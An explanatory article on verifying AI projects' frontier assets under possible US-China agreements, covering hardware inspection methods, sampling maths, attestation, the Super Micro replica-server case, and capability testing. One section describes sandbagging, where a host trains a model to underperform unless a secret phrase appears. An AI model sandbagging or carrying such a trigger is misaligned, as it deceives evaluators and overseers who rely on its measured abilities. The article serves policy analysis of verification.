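# Why it is costly to verify that an inspected AI site holds a project's most advanced assets

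## What inspectors are asked to confirm

Verification means checking what another party claims about its own conduct. Arms control has relied on it for decades. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In artificial intelligence, verification is still mostly a proposal. Researchers have suggested that rival states, or an international body acting for them, could send inspectors to sites where companies and governments develop the most capable AI systems. Even if the host lets inspectors in, it chooses what to show them, and they have to work out whether it is the best the host has.

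### What an AI project consists of

An AI project is a company, a government programme or a mixture of the two that builds advanced AI models. Much of a project is physical, and its basic unit is the AI chip, a processor for training and running large models. Nvidia, the leading American designer, sells several generations of chips, including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. A project networks thousands of chips into a cluster so that they can work on one task, and houses the cluster in a data center, which supplies electricity and removes heat. Compute is the amount of calculation this hardware makes available. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

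The hardware has to be so large because training takes so many operations. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). If one chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 might manage in practice, it would need nearly 800 years for such a run. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

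A project's state-of-the-art assets are the most capable chips, clusters, models and research it has at a given time, and they include much that inspectors cannot count by walking through a hall. Training produces a model's weights, the file of numbers that constitutes the model, and anyone with access can copy that file. The project also has code, training data, and staff who know which methods work and which ones failed. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, contrasts data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share, with compute, which is physical, measurable and hard to conceal at scale. According to the brief, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The brief also warns that the techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably to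 an outside party. Most proposals therefore start from the hardware.

### Why anyone would ask to see the best of it

Inspectors may be asked to confirm that AI developers are keeping to an agreed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, whose members would cap the size of training runs and curb dangerous AI research. The coalition would set the caps in FLOP and check them by tracking AI chips. Wasil and colleagues likewise focus on detecting training runs and data centers that exceed agreed sizes. Interest in such limits has spread beyond academic papers. The newsletter Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the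 development of automated AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that work on methods of controlling AI is short of time more than chips, energy or money, and that the US and Chinese governments could provide more time.

Inspectors enforcing a limit can check a project's most advanced asset instead of checking everything. For example, if the largest training run a project has ever done falls below the threshold, all its other runs do too. This saves effort only if the inspectors can easily confirm that the asset they are checking is the most advanced one.

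The other reason is reassurance about who is ahead. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The UN board argues more generally that a trusted source of information about AI capacities could lower the risk of an arms race. In this case there may be no threshold, because each side wants to know how far the other has got. A state that overestimates its rival's progress by a year may take risks to catch up.

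The two purposes give hosts different reasons to mislead. A project that exceeds a limit wants to look smaller than it is. In a race, a project that is behind may want to look bigger, to deter a rival or impress investors, while one that is ahead may prefer not to reveal its lead. An honest host also has a reason to withhold information. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. Because a project's best assets are also its most valuable secrets, a host that steers visitors away from them may be breaching an agreement or only guarding against theft, and the visitors can't easily tell which.

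### One claim in three parts

To confirm a host's claim that "this is our most advanced model", inspectors have to establish three things: that the model is what the host says it is (genuineness), that nothing better exists elsewhere in the project (completeness), and that both are still true when somebody relies on the finding (currency).

Most of the difficulty comes from completeness, the claim that the project has nothing of the same kind better than the asset on display. A single better item would refute this claim, so a photograph or an engineer's account could be enough to disprove it. To confirm it, inspectors need to know everything of that kind the project has, which they cannot learn by studying the displayed asset. They normally start from a declaration, the host's own list of its sites, equipment and activities, but a dishonest host would leave any better asset off that list.

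Inspectors can check the claim "this hall holds 10,000 chips of type X" by closing the doors, counting the chips and testing a sample. That may be slow and expensive, but the effort depends on the size of the hall, and they have an answer when they finish, regardless of what chips are elsewhere. To check the claim "this is our best", the effort depends on how much the project might own, rent or borrow, which the inspectors do not know when they begin.

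The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). A hall of 10,000 chips would hold about 1.1% of that number. The number sold may be much lower, since approval doesn't guarantee a sale and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200. But the 900,000 figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought earlier, chips made in China, and any smuggled chips.

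An inspector who searched every building in China could still miss a Chinese project's largest cluster, because it might be in another country. The UN board notes that developers can rent data-center capacity in other jurisdictions. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

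"Better" is also hard to define. Chips are fairly easy to rank by speed and memory, and clusters by the number of chips and the quality of the network between them. Models are harder to rank, since one may be better at programming and another at biology, and it is not clear how anyone would rank unpublished research. A project may well keep its largest cluster at one site and its strongest model at another. An agreement would have to specify which measure counts, or the host could choose whichever one favors the asset it is showing.

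Inspectors' findings need to be current because the field moves quickly. The UN board says the computing resources used for training have doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Suppose a project keeps exactly to this trend and shows inspectors its largest training run on the day it ends. A month later it could have a run 12% larger, and after six months one twice as large, without having lied. Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give early warning, meaning detection before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A correct finding does not meet that standard if it arrives too late or if people keep citing it for too long.

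### Three kinds of decoy

A decoy is anything a host shows inspectors so that they take it for the project's best. The three kinds of decoy differ in which part of the claim they make false and in how far inspectors must look to find out. The examples below are invented.

The crudest deception is a non-working replica. A host fills a hall with racks that have real casings, lights and fans but no functioning AI chips on their circuit boards, and runs its working chips in another province. The host's claim is false because the racks are not genuine AI hardware. Inspectors with the right instruments and enough access can establish this by examining the racks, without evidence from outside the hall.

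Inspectors cannot tell by testing a genuine item whether it is the best the project has, because that depends on what the project has elsewhere. Suppose an American company shows inspectors a hall full of H200s while its B200s run in the building next door. Every chip in the hall is authentic and passes every test. The company could likewise hand over the real weights of last year's model and not mention the one it finished in the spring. In both cases, the items are genuine, but the claim that they are the company's most advanced is false.

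Knowing a chip's model does not show whether it is the most advanced a project has, either. The Straits Times report describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-tier chip and, citing Bessent, as the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. A hall of H200s might therefore be a decoy at a company in California but contain the best chips a company in Hangzhou has, unless the Hangzhou company had obtained something better by another route. Even inspectors who know every chip on the market do not know which ones this project has.

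The hardest case to recognize is a genuine site that is not the project's most advanced one. Suppose a company opens a working research campus to inspectors, with current chips and a current model on the servers, while its largest training run is going on in a data center it has not mentioned. Nothing on the campus is fake or out of date, so even a comparison with the best equipment on the market would reveal no fault. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to hide such a data center, including building it underground or placing it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less notice.

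Real but less advanced assets are probably both harder to detect as decoys and cheaper to use than replicas. A project has to build a convincing replica, and its discovery is proof of bad faith. Most large projects already own older chips, older models and secondary sites, so showing those costs almost nothing, and a host that is caught can say that it misunderstood the request or that the better system was not yet ready. A claim can also become outdated without any decoy, when the project was honest on the day of the visit but has since built something better.

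### Where the US-China talks stand

Any serious inspection scheme would have to include the United States and China. The two countries have been discussing AI since their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, but neither has announced any plan to inspect the other's AI sites. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* judged the new dialogue vulnerable from the start to concerns over access, verification and relative advantage. It also noted that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no similar statement.

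The autumn talks dealt with warnings. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, but chip export controls were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system later that month. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, VOA (2026) reported that the alert system was not yet operational.

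Sharing test methods is useful, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts it among the most valuable possible results of the talks, giving as an example tests of whether a model can discover novel pathogens. But it is not a form of inspection, because a country can teach another how to run such a test without revealing which models it has run it on or how they scored.

The statements that followed the Shenzhen summit of 19 November went a little further. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the agreement appeared in no written statement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers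 few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when they would take effect or how the two countries would apply them. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The newest commitments are domestic. On 3 December, Trump administration officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to check the safety of their models, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. An auditor hired by a company to check safety has no mandate to tell Beijing whether the company has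 a better model elsewhere.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods. The UN board's list of methods suggests roughly what belongs in each category. Oversight relies on people, such as auditors and whistleblowers. Its most demanding version is whole-lab inspection, a proposal to place foreign inspectors inside AI companies with physical access and read-only access to logs, code and messages. Proof relies on records that are difficult to falsify, often using cryptography. Infrastructure relies on hardware, such as chips or power meters that report their measurements. Shih and colleagues call the three complementary and caution that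 the mechanisms vary in maturity.

Verification methods also differ in how much they can support a claim about a project's most advanced assets. A cryptographic record can show that a computation took place as the host described it, and a meter can show how much power a cluster drew. Both help confirm that what inspectors see is genuine, and a meter that runs continuously also helps confirm that it is current. Neither method can detect a cluster that the host never connected to the system. To confirm completeness, inspectors would need either people who know what else the project has or a chip count thorough enough to reveal a missing cluster.

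## Checking that the hardware on display is genuine

Inspectors can check on site whether the hardware is genuine. Some checks take an afternoon, while others take years of preparation. The quick ones are useful, but a hall full of replicas can pass several of them.

A hypothetical hall with 100,000 AI chips can give a rough idea of what the checks would cost. Each server holds eight chips, a common design for Nvidia's H100, and each rack holds four servers, which makes 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks. The hours and prices given for this hall are illustrative assumptions, because no agreement with such inspections is known to be in force and so there are no measured figures.

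### Counting racks and reading serial numbers

Counting the racks takes less labor than any other check. At ten seconds a rack, one person with almost no training can finish the hall in under nine hours. The count sets an upper limit on how many servers the hall can contain. If the host has declared 12,500 servers and there is room for only 9,000, the inspectors learn on the first day that the declaration is wrong.

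Counting servers cannot expose decoys, since a replica takes up as much space as a working server. A careful count is still worthwhile because it gives the inspectors their own numbered list of positions in the hall, which they will need if they want to pick servers at random later. If they use the host's list, the host can leave off racks it does not want inspected.

Inspectors can scan the serial number on each server's label and compare it with the manufacturer's sales records. A match shows that the manufacturer once made a unit with that number, and usually which model it was. If the labels are accurate, this can expose inferior equipment, such as H100 servers that the host has claimed are B200s. If the same number turns up at two sites a week apart, the host may have moved one set of servers between them to make its holdings look larger.

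Scanning all 12,500 servers at 15 seconds each takes about 52 hours of labor, or a little over one working day for a team of six. The work takes little skill but depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Chinese inspectors in California would need Nvidia's sales records, and American inspectors in Hangzhou might need Huawei's. Neither company has an obvious reason to show a foreign government its customer list.

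A label can be moved from one machine to another, so a scan may confirm the history of a server that is no longer there. Inspectors can also read the numbers electronically, since a running server can report which chips are inside it. This takes minutes for the whole hall and would expose a crude replica. But the report comes through software that the host controls, so unless the inspectors can verify that software, they still have to trust the host.

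### Opening a random sample

Next, a technician takes a server out of its rack, opens it, checks that the right boards and chips are there, then powers it up and runs a short diagnostic from the inspectors' own equipment. These checks catch empty casings and dead chips. Spotting an older chip that someone has relabelled takes more expertise, so at least some of the team must know the product well. The inspection can also disrupt the host's work, because a training run that uses the whole cluster may have to pause or switch to spare machines while a server is out.

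If testing each chip takes half an hour, testing all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about two and a half years for ten technicians. So inspectors would test a random sample, and they would need to work out how large it has to be.

Call the number of chips in the hall N, the number of fakes d and the number of chips tested n. The first fake escapes if it is among the untested chips, and the chance of that is 1 − n/N. If it escapes, one of the untested places is taken, so the chance that the second fake also escapes is 1 − n/(N − 1). This continues down to the last fake, whose chance is 1 − n/(N − d + 1). Multiplying the d factors together gives the exact chance of missing every fake. The factors are nearly equal, so little accuracy is lost by using the middle one for all of them:

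chance of missing all the fakes ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d

The inspectors decide how large a chance of failure they will accept and call it β. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2)(1 − β^(1/d))

IAEA inspectors use a formula of the same form to plan their checks on nuclear material. With β at 5%, the plan has a detection probability of 95%, meaning it finds at least one fake 95 times out of 100. The results for the invented hall are as follows.

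| Fakes among 100,000 chips | Chips to test (β = 5%) | Hours, at an assumed half hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 29 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | about 298 | about 150 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 1,475 |
| 10 | about 25,900 | about 12,950 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 47,500 |

Ten technicians working eight-hour days could do 150 hours of testing in two days and 1,475 hours in under four weeks. The 12,950 hours needed to find ten fakes would take them about 160 working days.

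The number of chips inspectors must test depends much more on the share that are fake than on the size of the hall. In a hall of a million chips with 10,000 fakes, the required sample is still about 298, because the share of fakes is still 1%. Inspectors need a large sample only to find a very small share of fakes, and here they mostly don't have to, because any deception large enough to be useful would show up in a small sample. A host gains nothing by faking ten chips in 100,000. To make its cluster look even a tenth larger than it is, it would have to fake roughly 10,000, and 29 tests would probably expose that.

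This argument depends on two conditions, and inspectors could lose either of them without noticing.

Each test must be able to tell a fake chip from a real one. If the test recognizes a fake only half the time, inspectors need about 600 tests instead of 298 to have the same chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 fakes. If the test cannot recognize a fake at all, no sample is large enough. For example, inspectors who look only at closed boxes would find no fakes even if they looked at all 100,000.

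The other condition is that the inspectors must choose the sample, and the host must not know it in advance. Throwing dice in the hall would be enough. The test must also follow the draw before the host has time to put a working server in the chosen place, so announcing the rack numbers the evening before would make the test useless. The inspectors also need a rule for refusals, because a host that can declare 1% of the racks off limits, on grounds of safety or secrecy, can keep 1,000 fakes from being tested. The simplest rule is to treat any rack that the inspectors may not open as a failed test.

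Inspectors do better to draw individual chips than whole servers, even though the technician has to open the server either way. A draw of about 298 chips gives a 95% chance of hitting a fake, whether the host has concentrated its 1,000 fakes in 125 servers or put one in each of 1,000 servers. If the inspectors draw servers instead, they must open about 295 for the same chance in the first case. In the second, 36 are enough, but the technicians have to test all eight chips in each. Since the inspectors don't know the pattern, they would have to plan for both.

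Even a perfect sample misses a genuine decoy, such as a hall of real H200s shown in place of B200s.

### Measuring power and heat

A power meter can measure the whole hall at once without anyone opening the equipment. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them needs roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, including its other parts. The 12,500 servers in the hypothetical hall would therefore draw about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so inspectors can also estimate power use by measuring the heat removed. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10°C, about 3,000 litres must flow through the hall every second.

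A hall of non-working replicas would draw almost no power, so this check exposes the crudest decoy without sampling. It also sets another upper limit on how many chips can be running, since a hall that draws 20 megawatts cannot be running 100,000 H100s at full load. An electrical engineer might need a day or two to install and calibrate the meters. Unlike any of the earlier checks, metering can then continue after the inspectors leave.

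Measuring a hall's electricity use does not identify the hardware inside, because older chips and electric heaters draw power too. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 125 megawatts for a day costs about $150,000, while a hundred thousand chips at an assumed $30,000 each cost $3 billion. A host that had built a replica hall could therefore afford to keep it drawing power during a visit, though doing so for a year would be harder to justify. A low reading is also inconclusive, since genuine chips draw much less power when idle. To rule out idling, inspectors have to ask for the chips to be kept busy, and they may as well choose the workload themselves.

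### Running a test workload

In this check, the inspectors time a computation they have brought themselves. The full hall should perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10²³ in an hour, based on the 4 × 10¹⁴ a second assumed earlier for an H100. If the inspectors set a task of that size and get the correct answer after an hour, the host has the computing power it claimed. If half the chips are replicas, the task takes two hours.

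For the right kind of task, the inspectors can check the answer without a large cluster of their own. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The host multiplies matrix A by matrix B and returns the product C. The inspectors pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and see whether that equals C times r. For tables with 100,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and the check takes about 6 × 10¹⁰, roughly 33,000 times fewer. Rounding aside, a wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and passes all of twenty independent checks less than once in a million times. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the method in the 1970s.

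A test workload can also distinguish between genuine chips of slightly different quality. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100. A task that needs 100 gigabytes on a single chip would run normally on an H200 but fail or run very slowly on an H100. Inspectors who suspected that chips had been relabelled could learn more from a few minutes of this test than from examining the casing.

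Timing is a poor way to detect small amounts of fakery. If 1% of the chips are fake, the one-hour job takes about 36 seconds longer, a difference that would be lost in the ordinary variation in a cluster's speed. Random sampling detects fakery at that level in two days. Inspectors can therefore use the workload to check the bulk of the hall and random sampling to look for exceptions.

Completing the workload also doesn't by itself show where the calculation took place. A host with another cluster could send the task there and return the answer through the hall. The inspectors would have to watch or cut the hall's outside connections during the test, or choose tasks in which the chips exchange data so often that distance would slow them down. A genuine cluster would also pass the test even if it were only the project's second best.

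Of the checks so far, this one demands the most from both sides. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, using the whole hall for an hour would cost $200,000, and stopping and restarting the host's own work would add to that. Trust is probably the harder problem, because the inspectors are asking a company to run a foreign government's program on the machines that may hold its most valuable models. The two sides could examine and agree on the code beforehand, leaving only the random numbers to be chosen on the day of the visit. That preparation might take skilled engineers several weeks, although the test itself takes only hours.

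### Asking the chips for attestation

Attestation moves the work of checking a chip from the inspector's visit to the factory, where the manufacturer places a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and records the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns that number with a statement of its identity and of certain software it is running, all signed with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key, which a replica lacks. A recording of an earlier response also fails, because it contains the wrong random number.

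Nvidia has offered attestation on its data-center chips since the H100. Each query takes seconds and many chips can respond at once, so inspectors could check all 100,000 in an afternoon instead of sampling them. Attestation is still the most demanding check because of the preparation it requires. Every chip must be built with the function, since nobody can add a protected key to a finished chip that has no place for one. The manufacturers must maintain the records, and engineers must set up the software on the host's servers. Both governments must also accept a manufacturer's assurance about its own products, so Beijing would be relying on an American company and Washington perhaps on a Chinese one.

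Attestation is only as reliable as the protection around the keys and the software, and researchers have found flaws in such protections. Even when attestation works, it identifies only the chips that the inspectors query, so it also misses a decoy site equipped with genuine chips.

### The Super Micro case

An export-control case shows in detail what happens when inspectors rely on the least demanding checks in this range. Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips, the most advanced of which require an American licence for export to China. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Department of Justice release of 19 March 2026, announced the indictment of three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in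 its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the indictment, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use, and the servers then went on to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say the orders came to about $2.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the chips.

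As the purchases grew, Super Micro's export-compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. It also asked whether the buyer owned enough data-center space for so many servers. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that it did, and that he arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry out an inspection in 2024.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025, and this time the auditors were supposed to see the servers. Prosecutors say that the real ones had already gone to China and that the rented warehouses held non-working replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, describes a text message in which Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to the indictment, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders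 within days.

The famous number in the case is a count that became public through a message from one of the accused. It may not be the number of replicas, which the Justice Department puts in the thousands and Gerut in the hundreds. It is also unclear whether anyone from the compliance team counted in person. One of its auditors was off site, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, and KEYT, a California broadcaster, reports that Sun gave this auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers.

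In December 2025 the US Commerce Department sent its own officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker set out some of the same replicas and moved labels and serial-number stickers onto them. They say Sun then answered the officer's questions under a false name, claiming to work for the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, but does not say in its release whether the officer was deceived.

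The release also does not explain how the scheme first came to light. It credits an investigation by the FBI, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Justice Department's own national security division. A grand jury indictment followed about three months after the December visit, and something the officer noticed may have contributed to it. But the evidence of fakery described in the release consists largely of encrypted messages among the participants and surveillance footage from the warehouse, and the release mentions no test of a server.

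The case has not gone to trial, and the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, to four counts, which The Indian Express lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). In June, Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027. Chang is at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

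### Why the replicas were hard to see and easy to test

By the prosecutors' account, each check relied on indirect evidence of a working server. The leases concerned the buyer's buildings, the audit produced a count and some pictures, and the serial numbers were on stickers. A replica can pass all of these checks, so applying them to every unit in the warehouses could still have found nothing wrong.

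By the sampling formula, the auditors would have needed to do little more to detect the scheme. If all 2,107 units were replicas, the first one an auditor opened and plugged in would have exposed it. If half were, testing five units at random would have given at least a 95% chance of finding a replica, and would have taken an afternoon at the assumed half hour each. Even if only 21 units, or 1%, had been fake, a sample of about 279 would have been enough for the same chance, and four technicians could have tested it in a week. Testing the servers would have been much less work than deceiving the auditors, since Gerut reports that Sun expected the staging to need about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to their hotel.

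Some of the more sophisticated checks would have been of limited use because the servers were supposedly in storage. A power meter on the warehouse would have read close to zero whether the servers were real or not, and a boxed server cannot run a workload or attest to its identity. Inspectors who find equipment in storage therefore have to insist on unpacking some of it and switching it on. They might also ask why a buyer would leave such sought-after computers in storage.

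The other failure was in the people, and no formula could have dealt with it. A sampling plan only works if an inspector is present, chooses the units and wants to know the answer. If the allegations are right, one auditor was "friendly", another was elsewhere, and the staff who organized access for the audits were helping the scheme. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates interviewed in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), said the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems fair about the outcome, but perhaps a little hard on a team that had held up shipments and asked for a second audit. The team's suspicions were sound, but it did not control who carried out the audit or what they touched.

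After Super Micro's accounting firm resigned in 2024, the board commissioned a review that examined 11 export transactions. The review found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls, and judged the compliance programme reasonable. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was partly under way that year. The 11 transactions may have had nothing to do with the Southeast Asian buyer, so this is weak evidence that the reviewers missed something in the transactions they examined. But it does illustrate how a favorable finding about a few transactions can be read as a finding about the whole company.

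### How far the case carries over to AI inspections

Prosecutors describe commercial smuggling by a few people who wanted to sell servers. A government trying to deceive another government's inspectors could do much better. It could fill a warehouse with working older chips instead of replicas, or borrow genuine new ones for the week of the visit. It would also control the kind of evidence that made this prosecution possible. The FBI could pursue the messages of people it could arrest, but a foreign inspector would not have that power over officials in the host country. However, an agreement between states could give inspectors a right to open and test equipment, and they would arrive expecting deception, whereas a company's own auditors may not expect it from a good customer.

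The inspections also had a different purpose. Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department were checking whether the servers the company had sold were still in Southeast Asia, and the replicas made it look as if they were. Nobody was checking whether these were the buyer's best servers, so if they had all been genuine and in working order, the inspectors would have been right to leave satisfied.

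## Checking that the models on display are the best the project has

Suppose inspectors have tested the hypothetical hall of 100,000 chips and found every chip genuine. They know how much the project could compute there, but an agreement about advanced AI would mostly be about what it has computed, which they don't yet know.

### Why the hardware does not identify the model

A chip that helped train a leading model looks and works the same as one used only to answer customers' questions. The next job overwrites whatever a calculation left in the chip's memory. A training run does leave files, mainly the weights and logs, but the host can copy, move or delete them.

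Moving the files takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, would fill two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A portable drive can hold that much, and a 10-gigabit network link could transfer it in about 27 minutes. With a day's notice, a host could send its best model to another city, delete the local copy and bring the model back after the inspectors had gone.

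The same chips can also run a leading model or an old one. The eight H100s in a server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so four of the hall's 12,500 servers could load the two-terabyte model. An engineer only has to load a different file to show last year's model instead. Attestation may identify some of the software running during the visit, but it cannot reveal what other files the project has.

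### Companies hold better models than the ones they release

An inspected project's best model may not be the one it sells. Companies usually test a new model before releasing it, and their own staff may use it in the meantime. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave outside evaluators access to its most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

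OpenAI has described such models itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published on 20 July, describes a model for long-running tasks that was in limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. In October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released.

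The most detailed case comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal research for 11 weeks. METR's report of 5 November listed three recent unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4). Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All three were better than any model the public had seen, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* An inspector who had looked at Anthropic's best public model that autumn would therefore have seen its fourth strongest at best.

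None of these companies was deceiving anyone, and we know about the models because the companies disclosed them. But the cases show how easily a host could pass off a released model as its best, with the plausible excuse that the stronger model was still being tested. An agreement would need a rule about when a model starts to count. Training runs save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a host could argue that every checkpoint is unfinished. A workable rule might be to count any weights that staff have scored on a benchmark or used in their work.

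### Testing the model on display

The most obvious way to assess a model is to test it. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. To find it, METR times people on a large set of tasks and then gives the model the same tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours has a time horizon of 12 hours.

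A good test result, if genuine, shows that the project has a model at least this capable, though it may also have better ones. A project that wants to look more advanced than it is could fake a high score by training the model on the test questions beforehand, or by secretly having people or a rented model answer them. Inspectors can counter this by bringing new questions and running the weights on machines with no outside connection. Looking less advanced is much easier, because the project only has to do badly on the test, so inspectors can't conclude from a low score that it lacks better models.

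Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A host could train a model to make mistakes unless the question contained a secret phrase, or it could withhold the software tools that its own staff use with the model. Safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests can also lower its score, even when the host has no bad intent. Inspectors with access to the weights could briefly retrain a copy on similar tasks, which may bring out a suppressed ability, but they still couldn't be sure they had found everything.

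When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI helped it guard against underperformance by providing the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the company's coding tools. Even so, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published account, a condition that inspectors from a rival state could hardly accept.

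Tests also run out of questions hard enough for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and others it can't in order to estimate the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom. If time horizons double every four months, as METR had found, the range covers more than a year of progress. A host could have a model several months ahead of the one on display, and both might fall within the same interval.

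By May, Claude Mythos Preview was completing some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, according to fasterplease's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR said measurements above that length were unreliable with the tasks it had then. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

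The 16-hour limit is therefore out of date, but models will outgrow newer task sets too. If the longest tasks in a new set were four times as long as the best model could manage, models would catch up in about seven months at that rate. Inspectors would need someone to keep writing harder tasks and timing people doing them for as long as the agreement lasted.

The new results also show how much a ranking can depend on the kind of task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that because benchmarks use tidy tasks with checkable answers, they overstate what models can do in real research.

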